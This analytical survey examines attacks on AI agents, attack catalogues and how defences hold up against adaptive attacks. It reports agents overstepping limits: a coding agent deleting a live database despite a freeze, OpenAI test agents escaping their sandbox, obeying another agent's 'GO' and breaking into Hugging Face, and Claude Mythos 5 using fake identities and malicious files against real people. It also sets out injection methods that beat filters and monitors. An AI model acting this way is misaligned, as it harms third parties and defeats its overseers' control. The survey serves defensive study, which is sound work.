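Shaikh and Montaruli call seven of their 25 types of tool poisoning fully novel, yet they match every type to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a long-standing catalogue of software flaws. Eleven fall under injection. They match a tool that changes its description after approval to an old class of flaw in which a program checks something and then uses it after it has changed. Some matches are strained. For example, attacks that persist from one phase of an agent's work to the next share an entry with a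 flaw in how objects in the programming language JavaScript inherit their properties.

Checking whether the old remedy still works is a more useful way to tell if an attack is new than looking for a matching category. An attack is old if both its mechanism and its remedy existed before agents. It is old with a new carrier if the mechanism is familiar but now works through text that a model reads, so the remedy covers only part of the problem. It is new if the mechanism depends on something that earlier software didn't do.

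| Attack | How far the old remedy helps | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to a support agent | Checking identities and claims before acting works as it does for human staff | Old |
| Theft by email, as in EchoLeak | Blocking outgoing requests stops the theft but not the injection | Old with a new carrier |
| Tool poisoning | Vetting tools and fixing their versions helps if reviewers read the descriptions as well as the code | Old with a new carrier |
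| Writing false entries directly into a memory store | Controlling who may write to the store prevents it | Old |
| Getting an agent to write false memories itself | Access controls don't help, because the agent is allowed to write | New |
| Malicious code in a skill | Scanning and sandboxing work as they do for other programs | Old |
| Malicious instructions in a skill | Vetting publishers helps, but judging an instruction requires knowing the circumstances | Old with a new carrier |
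| Instructions that spread between agents | Separating agents slows the spread but limits their cooperation | Old with a new carrier, on thin evidence |

The verdict that false memories are a new attack is the most debatable. The attack is distinctive because the victim's own software rewrites a stranger's claim as a fact about the user, and may later act on it without consulting the document it came from. But it could still be considered a form of stored cross-site scripting, because the attacker plants text in one place and waits for it to take effect in another. A memory system that recorded the source of every entry, and kept that record through every summary, would weaken the case for calling the attack new, because the agent could then treat the entry as a stranger's claim.

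## Incidents in which no outsider attacked the agent

Every attack described so far begins with someone who wants to misuse an agent, but some of the most serious incidents involved no such person. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had ordered a freeze on changes. In July 2026, agents in two separate security tests acted against real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. If agent security only means stopping outsiders from hijacking agents, it excludes all of these cases, yet the organisations that ran the two tests both declared security incidents.

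### The deleted database

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Despite a code freeze, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered, but Replit's rollback feature restored it. Lemkin described the events on X as they happened.

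The agent also wrote that it had panicked. A model's explanation of its own mistake is more generated text, so it is poor evidence of the cause. The product's design explains more, because the agent could change the live database while developing the application, and the freeze existed only as an instruction in the prompt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, which, unlike the freeze, is a deterministic safeguard. It also said it was working on a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything.

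### The OpenAI evaluation that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The agents were not supposed to have internet access or to communicate with agents working on other tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents gained internet access through an internal service for installing software packages, and used the same service as a message board. Some then looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

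| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet during training |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity takes the package service down; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents use exposed passwords and unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
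| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents; it tells Hugging Face and then the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full findings |

An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a separate investigation by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

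Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no tampering with the public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and informed the police. OpenAI later added that its agents had copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

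The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read about the benchmark online and believed that the grader would also check how they got it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the agents' persistence. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had rewarded similar kinds of cheating. They also adopted each other's goals. One agent had stopped because it considered an attack on Hugging Face's systems unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. An agent that obeys a stranger's email makes much the same mistake, since neither the stranger nor the other agent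 has any authority to give it orders. Other agents read the board and refused to take part.

OpenAI's account of its own part changed over the summer. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal and said its security team had discovered the activity. In August, it acknowledged that staff had seen warning signs in late May, which had not reached the people handling the July outage. By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the models it planned to deploy, and its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in such training or in evaluations. After the most severe alerts, staff must halt the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

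When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the harness and system prompt that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

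ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them.

### The UK test of Claude Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what attackers could do with advanced models. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had been trying to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had run the exercise 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

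In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, sent malicious files to real people, and tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's coding agents. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected one of the files opened it in an isolated environment. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, and found no evidence of real-world harm. It also admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm, because people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped the agent.

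Unlike OpenAI's agents, these were given internet access by the testers. AISI had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the task within its limits, but agents also went beyond those limits in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block actions during a test.

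AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these "impacted real people and organizations." This is compatible with AISI's finding of no harm, since a maintainer who has to fend off fake accounts is affected even if the code is never accepted. Anthropic also called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

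UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) explains that AISI looked beyond its own security mistakes because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision, so it matters when and why the models exceed their limits. During the test, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested whether that belief explained the attack.

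The researchers took the summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers added a section with instructions not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five of the six other models in the comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

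A mistaken belief that the maintainer was simulated is therefore not enough to explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, finding reasons to treat its chosen approach as acceptable. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for a coding agent, though many human developers also keep such files. But the experiment began when the model was already about to attack, and it might have acted differently if the experiment had started earlier. The gap between answers and actions also depended on the question, and was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. One newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, possibly because it more often wrote that it might be under evaluation.

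Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models entered real systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a partner had connected them by mistake. Anthropic searched about 481 million of its transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare, at least in the material Anthropic keeps from tests and training, but it doesn't show how often they happen with agents used at other companies.

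### Which of these count as agent security

Definitions classify the three incidents differently. Truong-Le and colleagues, who collected published attacks, don't count ordinary model errors. The Frontier Model Forum covers accidental harm as well as attacks, and notes that the same safeguards can reduce both. Forrester starts from the agent's intent, whether or not anyone has interfered with the agent.

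| Incident | Attacks without model errors (Truong-Le and colleagues) | Attacks and accidents (Frontier Model Forum) | Intent (Forrester) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database | Left out | Included as an accident | Included: the agent broke its user's freeze |
| Hugging Face | No outsider attacked OpenAI's agents, but Hugging Face suffered an attack | Hard to call an accident, since some agents wrote that the attack was unauthorised | Included: the agents abandoned the exercise to look for its answers |
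| UK AISI test | Left out, except for the instructions that Mythos 5 planted for other agents | Hard to call an accident, since the model disguised what it was doing | Included: the agent went beyond the test |

The narrow boundary suits a catalogue of attacks because defenders can look for and block an attack's source and route, whereas a list of every mistake a model might make would be endless. But whether an incident counts as an attack depends on whose point of view one takes. Hugging Face at first described an "attacker" and suspected that someone had removed a model's safety limits. Its repairs would have been much the same if it had been right. The law may treat an intrusion differently when no person intended it. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the offence lies in knowingly hacking a website, and that the law on hacking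 by AI is still unclear.

The Frontier Model Forum's point about shared safeguards holds up fairly well in all three cases. A separate test database would have protected Lemkin's data from a hijacked agent as well as a careless one. If AISI had let its agents reach only the sites they needed for downloading tools, Mythos 5 probably could not have approached the maintainer. OpenAI had such a restriction, but its agents got around it through previously unknown flaws in the one service they were allowed to use. Even a fixed rule can therefore fail if the software that enforces it is flawed.

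Other safeguards only help against attackers. A filter for injected instructions would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database, because no hostile text was involved. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, a safeguard that a security programme designed only around attackers might leave out.

Forrester's boundary covers all three incidents, but to apply it a security team has to know what an agent is trying to do. OpenAI's agents often wrote down their doubts and plans, so monitoring their reasoning looks promising in their case. The runs that Järviniemi and colleagues studied are less encouraging, because only 11% to 57% of those that ended in an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm. They also cite Anthropic's judgement that a monitor would probably have missed the problem in the company's own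 earlier incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. Asking an agent about its intentions is no more reliable, since Mythos 5 could describe an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

People who want to limit damage don't need to settle this dispute, because a rule can block an action whatever caused it. The dispute matters more to anyone who relies on a list of attacks. Even a complete list would not have helped Lemkin foresee the deletion. If Gartner is right to expect more trouble from breaches of companies' own policies than from attackers, most unauthorised transactions by agents will have causes that are not on such a list.

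## How complete the published lists of attacks are

Even a list limited to deliberate attacks depends on where its compilers look and what they count as one attack. Published lists of attacks on agents range from ten entries to 284, largely because their compilers made these decisions differently. None of the lists is complete, and the shorter ones were not meant to be.

### OWASP's 15 threats and its Top 10

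OWASP, the organisation that catalogues software weaknesses, published its first list for agents in February 2025. Tech Jacks Solutions counts 15 threats in that version, among them memory poisoning, tool misuse and the impersonation of agents or users. OWASP's December update, *Agentic AI* (2025), lists 17. The two additions are abuse of the protocols that agents use to communicate, and supply chain compromise, in which a harmful model, library or tool becomes part of an agent.

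The December document still contains a passage, apparently left over from the earlier version, explaining that supply chain compromise has no entry because OWASP's separate list for language models already covered it. The total rose partly because the editors changed their minds about where a known threat belonged. OWASP also refers readers to six other catalogues for threats that aren't specific to agents, so a company that used only this list would miss many ordinary software flaws.

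In the same month, OWASP (2025) released a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. It took more than a year of work, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies. A review board with members from organisations including NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the project's leaders, writes in the slides *Agentic Security* that the list aims to focus attention on the top risks by combining real incidents with expert views.

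| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident OWASP names |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with permissions it should not have | None |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Poisoned or fake tools, models or other components reach the agent as it runs | An exploit of GitHub's MCP server |
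| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Planted information shapes later behaviour | An attack on Gemini's memory |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents | None |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | None |
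| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts like an insider threat | The database that Replit's agent deleted |

The incidents come from the list's launch announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), which states that these "are not theoretical risks". That claim is better supported for the six entries with a named incident than for the other four, for which Sotiropoulos gives scenarios, such as a security agent that mistakes harmless traffic for an attack and causes other agents to shut down the network. Neither the announcement nor the slides give scores or incident counts to explain why these ten were chosen. The experts may well have chosen correctly, but the list records their priorities rather than all known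 attacks.

A Top 10 also has to leave things out. The longer list has separate entries for resource overload and untraceable actions, but the Top 10 does not.

OWASP had not revised its Top 10 for agents by early December 2026. The edition on its website has "for 2026" in its title, but OWASP (2025) published it a year earlier. In November, OWASP released a second version of a companion guide for builders, *Securing Agentic Applications V2*. It had also updated its older Top 10 for applications built on language models in September (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection kept first place in that list despite few incidents, as Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, so the ranking must depend on more than how often each problem has caused harm. Excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, according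 to Constantin (2026) in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*.

### MITRE ATLAS and Chu's seven layers

MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is organised around techniques, the individual steps an attacker takes to reach a goal. This makes it useful for reconstructing an incident or planning a test. Baek and colleagues consulted ATLAS and OWASP's material to find attack patterns that might not yet have appeared in peer-reviewed research.

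Chu starts from the parts of the agent instead. The seven layers in this model are the foundation model, its reasoning and planning, memory, tool use, coordination between agents, the ecosystem of installed tools and packages, and governance. Chu adds four classes of delay between planting an attack and its effect:

- no delay
- a delay within one session
- a delay across sessions
- a delay unrelated to sessions, as when a backdoor in a model waits for a trigger

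Chu placed 116 papers from January 2021 to April 2026 on a grid of 28 cells, one for each combination of seven layers and four delays. Some papers are in more than one cell, so there are 144 placements.

The grid has empty spaces that show where research is missing, which a plain list doesn't. The six cells where the top three layers meet the two longest delays make up 21% of the grid but contain only nine placements (6.3%). Chu judges the threats in this region to be the most severe, and gives secret collusion between agents as an example. The 6.3% is a count, but it depends on a single person's coding. Chu waived the usual minimum number of citations for recent preprints on neglected areas, which should have made the gap look smaller, so the gap is probably real, at least in the published research.

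Chu also found no benchmark that tested attacks with either of the two longest delays, but MemoryDojo now covers memory.

Chu also argues that OWASP and ATLAS labels can lead defenders to the wrong safeguard. In one incident, an MCP tool for sending email secretly copied messages to an outsider. In another, a file in a software project could make GitHub Copilot run an attacker's code. Both fall under "insecure plugin design" in an OWASP list for language models. Chu places the email tool in the ecosystem layer, where the remedy is to verify what the company installs, and the Copilot flaw in the tool layer, where the remedy is to isolate what tools return.

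The two incidents seem to need different remedies. But Chu took the label from an old edition of OWASP's list for language models, and the 2025 edition has no such category. Chu also uses the layers to decide which remedy each attack gets, so the comparison isn't independent evidence that layers are a better guide than OWASP's labels.

### The 284 attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' catalogue

Truong-Le and colleagues made the most detailed count of attacks. They screened 186 sources published or disclosed up to July 2026 and kept 98, including academic papers, security advisories and incident reports. Two people independently recorded the attacks in these sources, and a resolver settled their disagreements. The catalogue has 284 attacks in eight classes, along with 452 safeguards.

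Two attacks counted as different if the mechanism or the part under attack differed materially. A difference in the access the attacker needed, the way the content arrived or the event that activated it also counted if it changed the process itself. New wording, a different model or a different goal was not enough. Hidden instructions in a web page and in an email can therefore count as one attack, because both rely on the model confusing instructions with data. A single skill can contain two attacks if one relies on the agent following a sentence and the other on the computer running a script.

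| Class | Sources | Attacks | Share of attacks | Attacks per source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, MCP and the agent's actions | 21 | 70 | 24.7% | 3.3 |
| Prompt injection and action hijacking | 38 | 57 | 20.1% | 1.5 |
| Skills and supply chain | 17 | 51 | 18.0% | 3.0 |
| Poisoned memory and document stores | 21 | 34 | 12.0% | 1.6 |
| Computer-use and coding agents | 10 | 24 | 8.5% | 2.4 |
| Backdoors that wait for a trigger | 14 | 19 | 6.7% | 1.4 |
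| Attacks between agents | 12 | 18 | 6.3% | 1.5 |
| Manipulation of goals, tasks and plans | 4 | 11 | 3.9% | 2.8 |

The shares describe what has been published and don't measure how dangerous each kind of attack is. Tools have the most attacks, but more sources deal with prompt injection. The last column, calculated from the other figures, suggests this may be because research on prompt injection keeps returning to the same few mechanisms, while each source on tools or skills still adds several new ones. The coders may also have divided attacks on tools more finely.

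The search method affected the totals. Truong-Le and colleagues searched separately for several topics. The search for skills and supply chains produced 50 candidates, while the one for attacks between agents produced eight. They warn against treating the collection as exhaustive, although their first research question asks for "a comprehensive list of malicious attack vectors". Not all 284 attacks are proven. Some took place in the real world, others worked in a test environment, and some exist only as descriptions.

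### Which attacks researchers have tested

Baek and colleagues distinguish threats that people have described from those that anyone has tried on a working agent. Their September 2026 review covers 66 studies from 2022 to 2026. They looked more closely at 22 that carried out at least one attack and released materials such as code, attack prompts or data. For each study, they recorded which part of the agent the attack affected, which boundary it crossed, which security property it broke and how the agent was built.

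Most of the evidence concerned attacks on prompts and reasoning, on memory, and on tools. The studies concentrated on single agents, with less coverage of interactions between agents and people and of threats that persist or develop over a long time. The review also covered 11 benchmarks, but 10 of them came with studies already in the collection, so they are not an independent check.

Four entries in OWASP's Top 10 have no named incident. Three of them, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of human trust, are in the areas where Baek and colleagues found fewer tests. OWASP may be right to include these three, but so far the support for them is mainly expert judgement. Baek and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the studies they selected. If a company tested groups of agents and kept its attack prompts secret, for example, its work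 would not be among the 22.

### Why the lists stay incomplete

Some attacks are missing because the component they exploit is new. Anthropic introduced its format for skills months after OWASP published its first list for agents, so the list could not have included attacks that exploit it. By July 2026, skills and the rest of the supply chain accounted for 51 of the attacks in Truong-Le and colleagues' catalogue.

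Other attacks combine parts that are harmless separately. OWASP describes an agent that retrieves sensitive data through one tool and then includes it in a response that an unauthorised person can see, although each tool does only what it is allowed to do. An agent with 20 tools has 380 possible sequences of two different tools and 6,840 of three. Most are harmless, but whether a particular sequence does damage can depend on the data and on who sees the result, so nobody could list all the harmful ones in advance.

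Lists of attacks can also miss delayed ones. If a backdoor responds only to a certain phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase may never trigger it, and Chu points out that the possible triggers are unlimited. Chu also describes how an agent's behaviour can slowly worsen through long exposure to biased material. No single message is malicious in that case, so there is arguably no discrete attack to list.

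The lists are also incomplete because researchers study what they can easily test and publish, and a single agent in a short session is the easiest case. Chu's search mostly excluded vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where practitioners often disclose attacks first. Truong-Le and colleagues included advisories, but both surveys miss attacks that companies keep secret.

The totals also count different kinds of things. Tech Jacks Solutions lists OWASP's 15 threats alongside nine techniques from MITRE ATLAS and 39 threats from MAESTRO, a method for finding threats layer by layer. MAESTRO has more partly because it also covers older threats to machine learning and ordinary applications. A single OWASP threat, such as tool misuse, could cover dozens of entries in Truong-Le and colleagues' catalogue. Adding these totals together makes no sense, and they don't show that one list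 is 19 times as complete as another.

According to Truong-Le and colleagues, common names for attacks mix up what delivers an attack, how it works and what effect it has. OWASP's Top 10 has the same problem, since "supply chain" describes where an attack comes from and "unexpected code execution" describes its result.

In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker plants text that causes a GitHub tool to return suggestions for further actions. The agent follows them and uses its own credentials to leak data or delete a project. OWASP classifies this as a supply chain vulnerability, but it could also be goal hijacking, tool misuse or privilege abuse. People who count incidents by category will therefore get different totals depending on which label they choose.

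### Two coders and an estimate of 428

Truong-Le and colleagues show how much the number of attacks counted depends on where one attack ends and another begins. One coder recorded 280 attacks and the other 251. Both recorded 164 of the same attacks, while 116 were recorded only by the first and 87 only by the second, making 367 different records in total.

It is tempting to use these figures to estimate how many attacks both coders missed. Ecologists do something similar when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If 65% of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about 65% of all the fish. Here, the first coder had also recorded 164 of the second coder's 251 attacks, or 65%. If 280 attacks are 65% of the total, the total is

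280 × 251 ÷ 164 ≈ 428.

By this estimate, which Truong-Le and colleagues do not make themselves, both coders missed about 61 attacks.

The method works only if one can tell whether two coders have recorded the same attack, and this was the main difficulty. Suppose a source describes hidden instructions in web pages and in emails. If one coder records this as one attack and the other as two, at least one record will have no match, even though both coders noticed everything in the source. The formula treats the unmatched record as a sign of further attacks that nobody has found.

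The resolver ended up with 284 attacks, not 428. That is 83 fewer than the coders' combined 367 and only four more than the first coder's total. If all 83 surplus records were duplicates under different descriptions, the coders really shared 247 attacks, and the same formula gives

280 × 251 ÷ 247 ≈ 285.

On that assumption, the coders missed almost nothing. The assumption is probably too generous, because the resolver also decided whether each record was an attack and may have rejected some. Even so, most of the apparent shortfall could come from differences in how the coders divided the same material.

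Even with perfect matching, the estimate would cover only attacks described in the 98 sources that both coders read. Both coders were also more likely to notice prominent attacks, which would increase their overlap and make the estimate too low, whereas mismatched records make it too high. Because these errors work in opposite directions, 428 is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

The coders also disagreed about classification. Of the 159 attacks that both recorded and fully classified, they put 125 (79%) in the same class. In one disputed case, a hidden backdoor took effect when the agent used a tool. One coder classified it as an attack on tools, because the harm appeared there, and the other as a backdoor. The resolver chose backdoor, because using the tool only gave the backdoor a chance to take effect. The 79% may overstate how well others could repeat the work, since it leaves out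 every attack that only one coder recorded.

### How one could tell that discovery is slowing

If researchers were running out of new attacks, each additional source would add fewer of them. Someone could check this with Truong-Le and colleagues' published records by ordering the 98 sources by date and counting the attacks in each that no earlier source had described. The count would need to use one definition of an attack throughout and separate new mechanisms from variations on old ones. A decline would be stronger evidence if it appeared in every class, including the neglected ones, because researchers may have run out of only the attacks that are easy to test.

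The fish-counting method would work better if several teams attacked the same agent separately, with equal time and an agreed definition of an attack. If each new team found almost nothing that the others had missed, the list for that agent would probably be close to complete, at least for attacks within the teams' skills. A harder test would be to check, for real incidents that occurred after a list was published, whether a company that had followed the list would have had the right safeguard in place. It isn't enough for an incident to fit one of the list's categories, because nearly any incident fits a category as broad as "tool misuse".

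The existing figures don't show how complete the published lists are. OWASP's longer list grew by only two entries in ten months, but its editors decide how broad each entry is, and a Top 10 has ten entries however many attacks exist. In the last year of Chu's search, the number of papers on memory attacks that cross sessions rose from three to six, and the number on immediate attacks through installed tools and packages rose from four to eight. Research was still growing, but later papers may have studied mechanisms that earlier ones had already described, and Chu's looser rules for recent preprints may have added to the increase.

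Any slowdown might also be temporary. MCP and skills each gave attackers something new to exploit soon after developers adopted them, and the next widely used component could do the same. Researchers could eventually find most of the practical attacks on agents if developers stopped changing how agents work.

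## Whether current defences hold up when tested

A company that can't list every attack on its agents can still ask which safeguards have stopped the known ones. Many safeguards have been proposed, but there is little evidence for most of them. Truong-Le and colleagues catalogued 284 attacks, 452 safeguards and 660 links between a safeguard and an attack. They counted a link when a source explicitly proposed the safeguard against that attack or tested it. Researchers had tested only 278 of the links (42%).

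| Rating | What it means | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The safeguard addresses the attack's core mechanism, and few attacks still succeed under the conditions of the test | 32 |
| Partial | The safeguard clearly reduces attacks or their effects but leaves important gaps | 107 |
| Limited | The protection is weak, indirect or easily broken | 139 |
| Not evaluated | A source recommends the safeguard but nobody has tried it on that attack | 382 |

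A filter that looks for improbable wording gave only limited protection against AgentPoison, which plants entries in an agent's memory. A method that gets an agent to correct itself after acting on a poisoned tool description received a partial rating because it may reduce the damage without preventing the first wrong action.

More than half of the safeguards (247) are preventive, and another 141 try to detect suspicious content or behaviour. Only 48 limit the damage from a successful attack, for example through sandboxes or restricted permissions. Another 16 deal with repair or recovery.

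These counts are rough. One coder recorded 412 safeguards and the other 218. They had 172 in common and agreed on the type for 69% of those. The ratings may also reflect how researchers choose their tests, since someone publishing a new attack has reason to try it on defences it can beat, and someone publishing a new defence can choose attacks it can stop. One safeguard can appear in several links, so there may be fewer than 32 distinct strong safeguards.

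### Why fixed tests flatter a defence

The easiest way to test a defence is to run a saved collection of attacks against it and count how many succeed. Other teams can repeat the test and compare their results. But people wrote the saved attacks to beat earlier models, and the developers of a new defence may have trained it on similar examples. A real attacker whose first attempt fails can also reword the attack, try another pretext, or study the defence for gaps.

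In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that a defence should have to withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat that particular defence. Cryptographers have long held their own systems to this standard by assuming that the attacker knows the design. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found that defences with almost perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Baek and colleagues found only limited adaptive testing of defences in the studies and benchmarks they reviewed.

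### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences. Some protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to work.

The automated attacks run in a loop in which a program proposes malicious text, scores the target's response and uses the most promising versions to write the next batch. One attack searched through variations suggested by a language model, another trained the attacking model with reinforcement learning, and a third used the target model's internal workings to calculate changes to the text. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

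| Approach | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Remind the model what the user asked for, or mark which text to trust | Above 95% for all three defences |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist attacks in general | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Use a separate model to flag malicious text | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for PIGuard |
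| Secret checks | Run a hidden test that an injection should disturb | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows its design; the other defence also failed |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that add instructions, and 2% against one of those that rely on training.

Many of the successful injections looked like routine company rules. In one, the rule was that whenever the agent rescheduled a meeting, it also had to delete a certain file. A filter strict enough to flag this rule would also block many genuine notices.

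MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with only an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from an injection and not from the user. The automated search found injections that took effect only in the first run. It found them by chance at first, then more reliably once the attacker knew how MELON worked.

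On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants succeeded every time. This shows that a defence can pass an automated test and still be easy for people to break. It doesn't show that a typical person is better at attacking than the program, because the comparison is between one program and the combined efforts of a crowd.

The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power and did not try to minimise how much a successful attack needed. In some tests the attacker could also see how confident a filter was, which a stranger sending an email usually can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. All 12 defences depended on a model to resist or recognise malicious text, so the results are strong evidence against relying on probabilistic safeguards alone. The team did not attack fixed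 rules such as those in CaMeL, so the results don't show how well those hold up.

### What newer models withstand

Some developers now use adaptive attackers to train their models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. This approach resembles the only kind of training that Nasr and colleagues consider effective, in which developers keep generating new attacks while the model learns.

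Results improved quickly in 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that direct attacks succeeded against the newer model 0.01% of the time and indirect attacks 0.21% of the time. OpenAI has also retired two older injection tests because recent models pass almost every case in them.

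These rates are averages per attempt. They may also make Astra look somewhat more secure than it is, because OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train and to test it. In its fixed jailbreak tests, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacking model that it had kept out of training. A test like that gives a better idea of how a model will handle unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic has reported similar progress. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios in which Claude Opus 5 controlled a web browser. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that attacks had hijacked an earlier model, Opus 4.8, about 31% of the time before safeguards engaged. The model may not account for the whole difference, because The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune within Anthropic's own software. The test also does not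 rule out a low failure rate. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, even a true failure rate of 2.3% would produce no failures in about one such test in 20.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But in Anthropic's tests of agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. A model can therefore be good at ignoring instructions injected by a third party and still be too willing to help a user who wants to do harm.

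Google's defences are harder to assess because, according to VentureBeat, it published only relative improvements in resistance to injection for Gemini 3. A company can't estimate its own risk from those without knowing the original rate of successful attacks.

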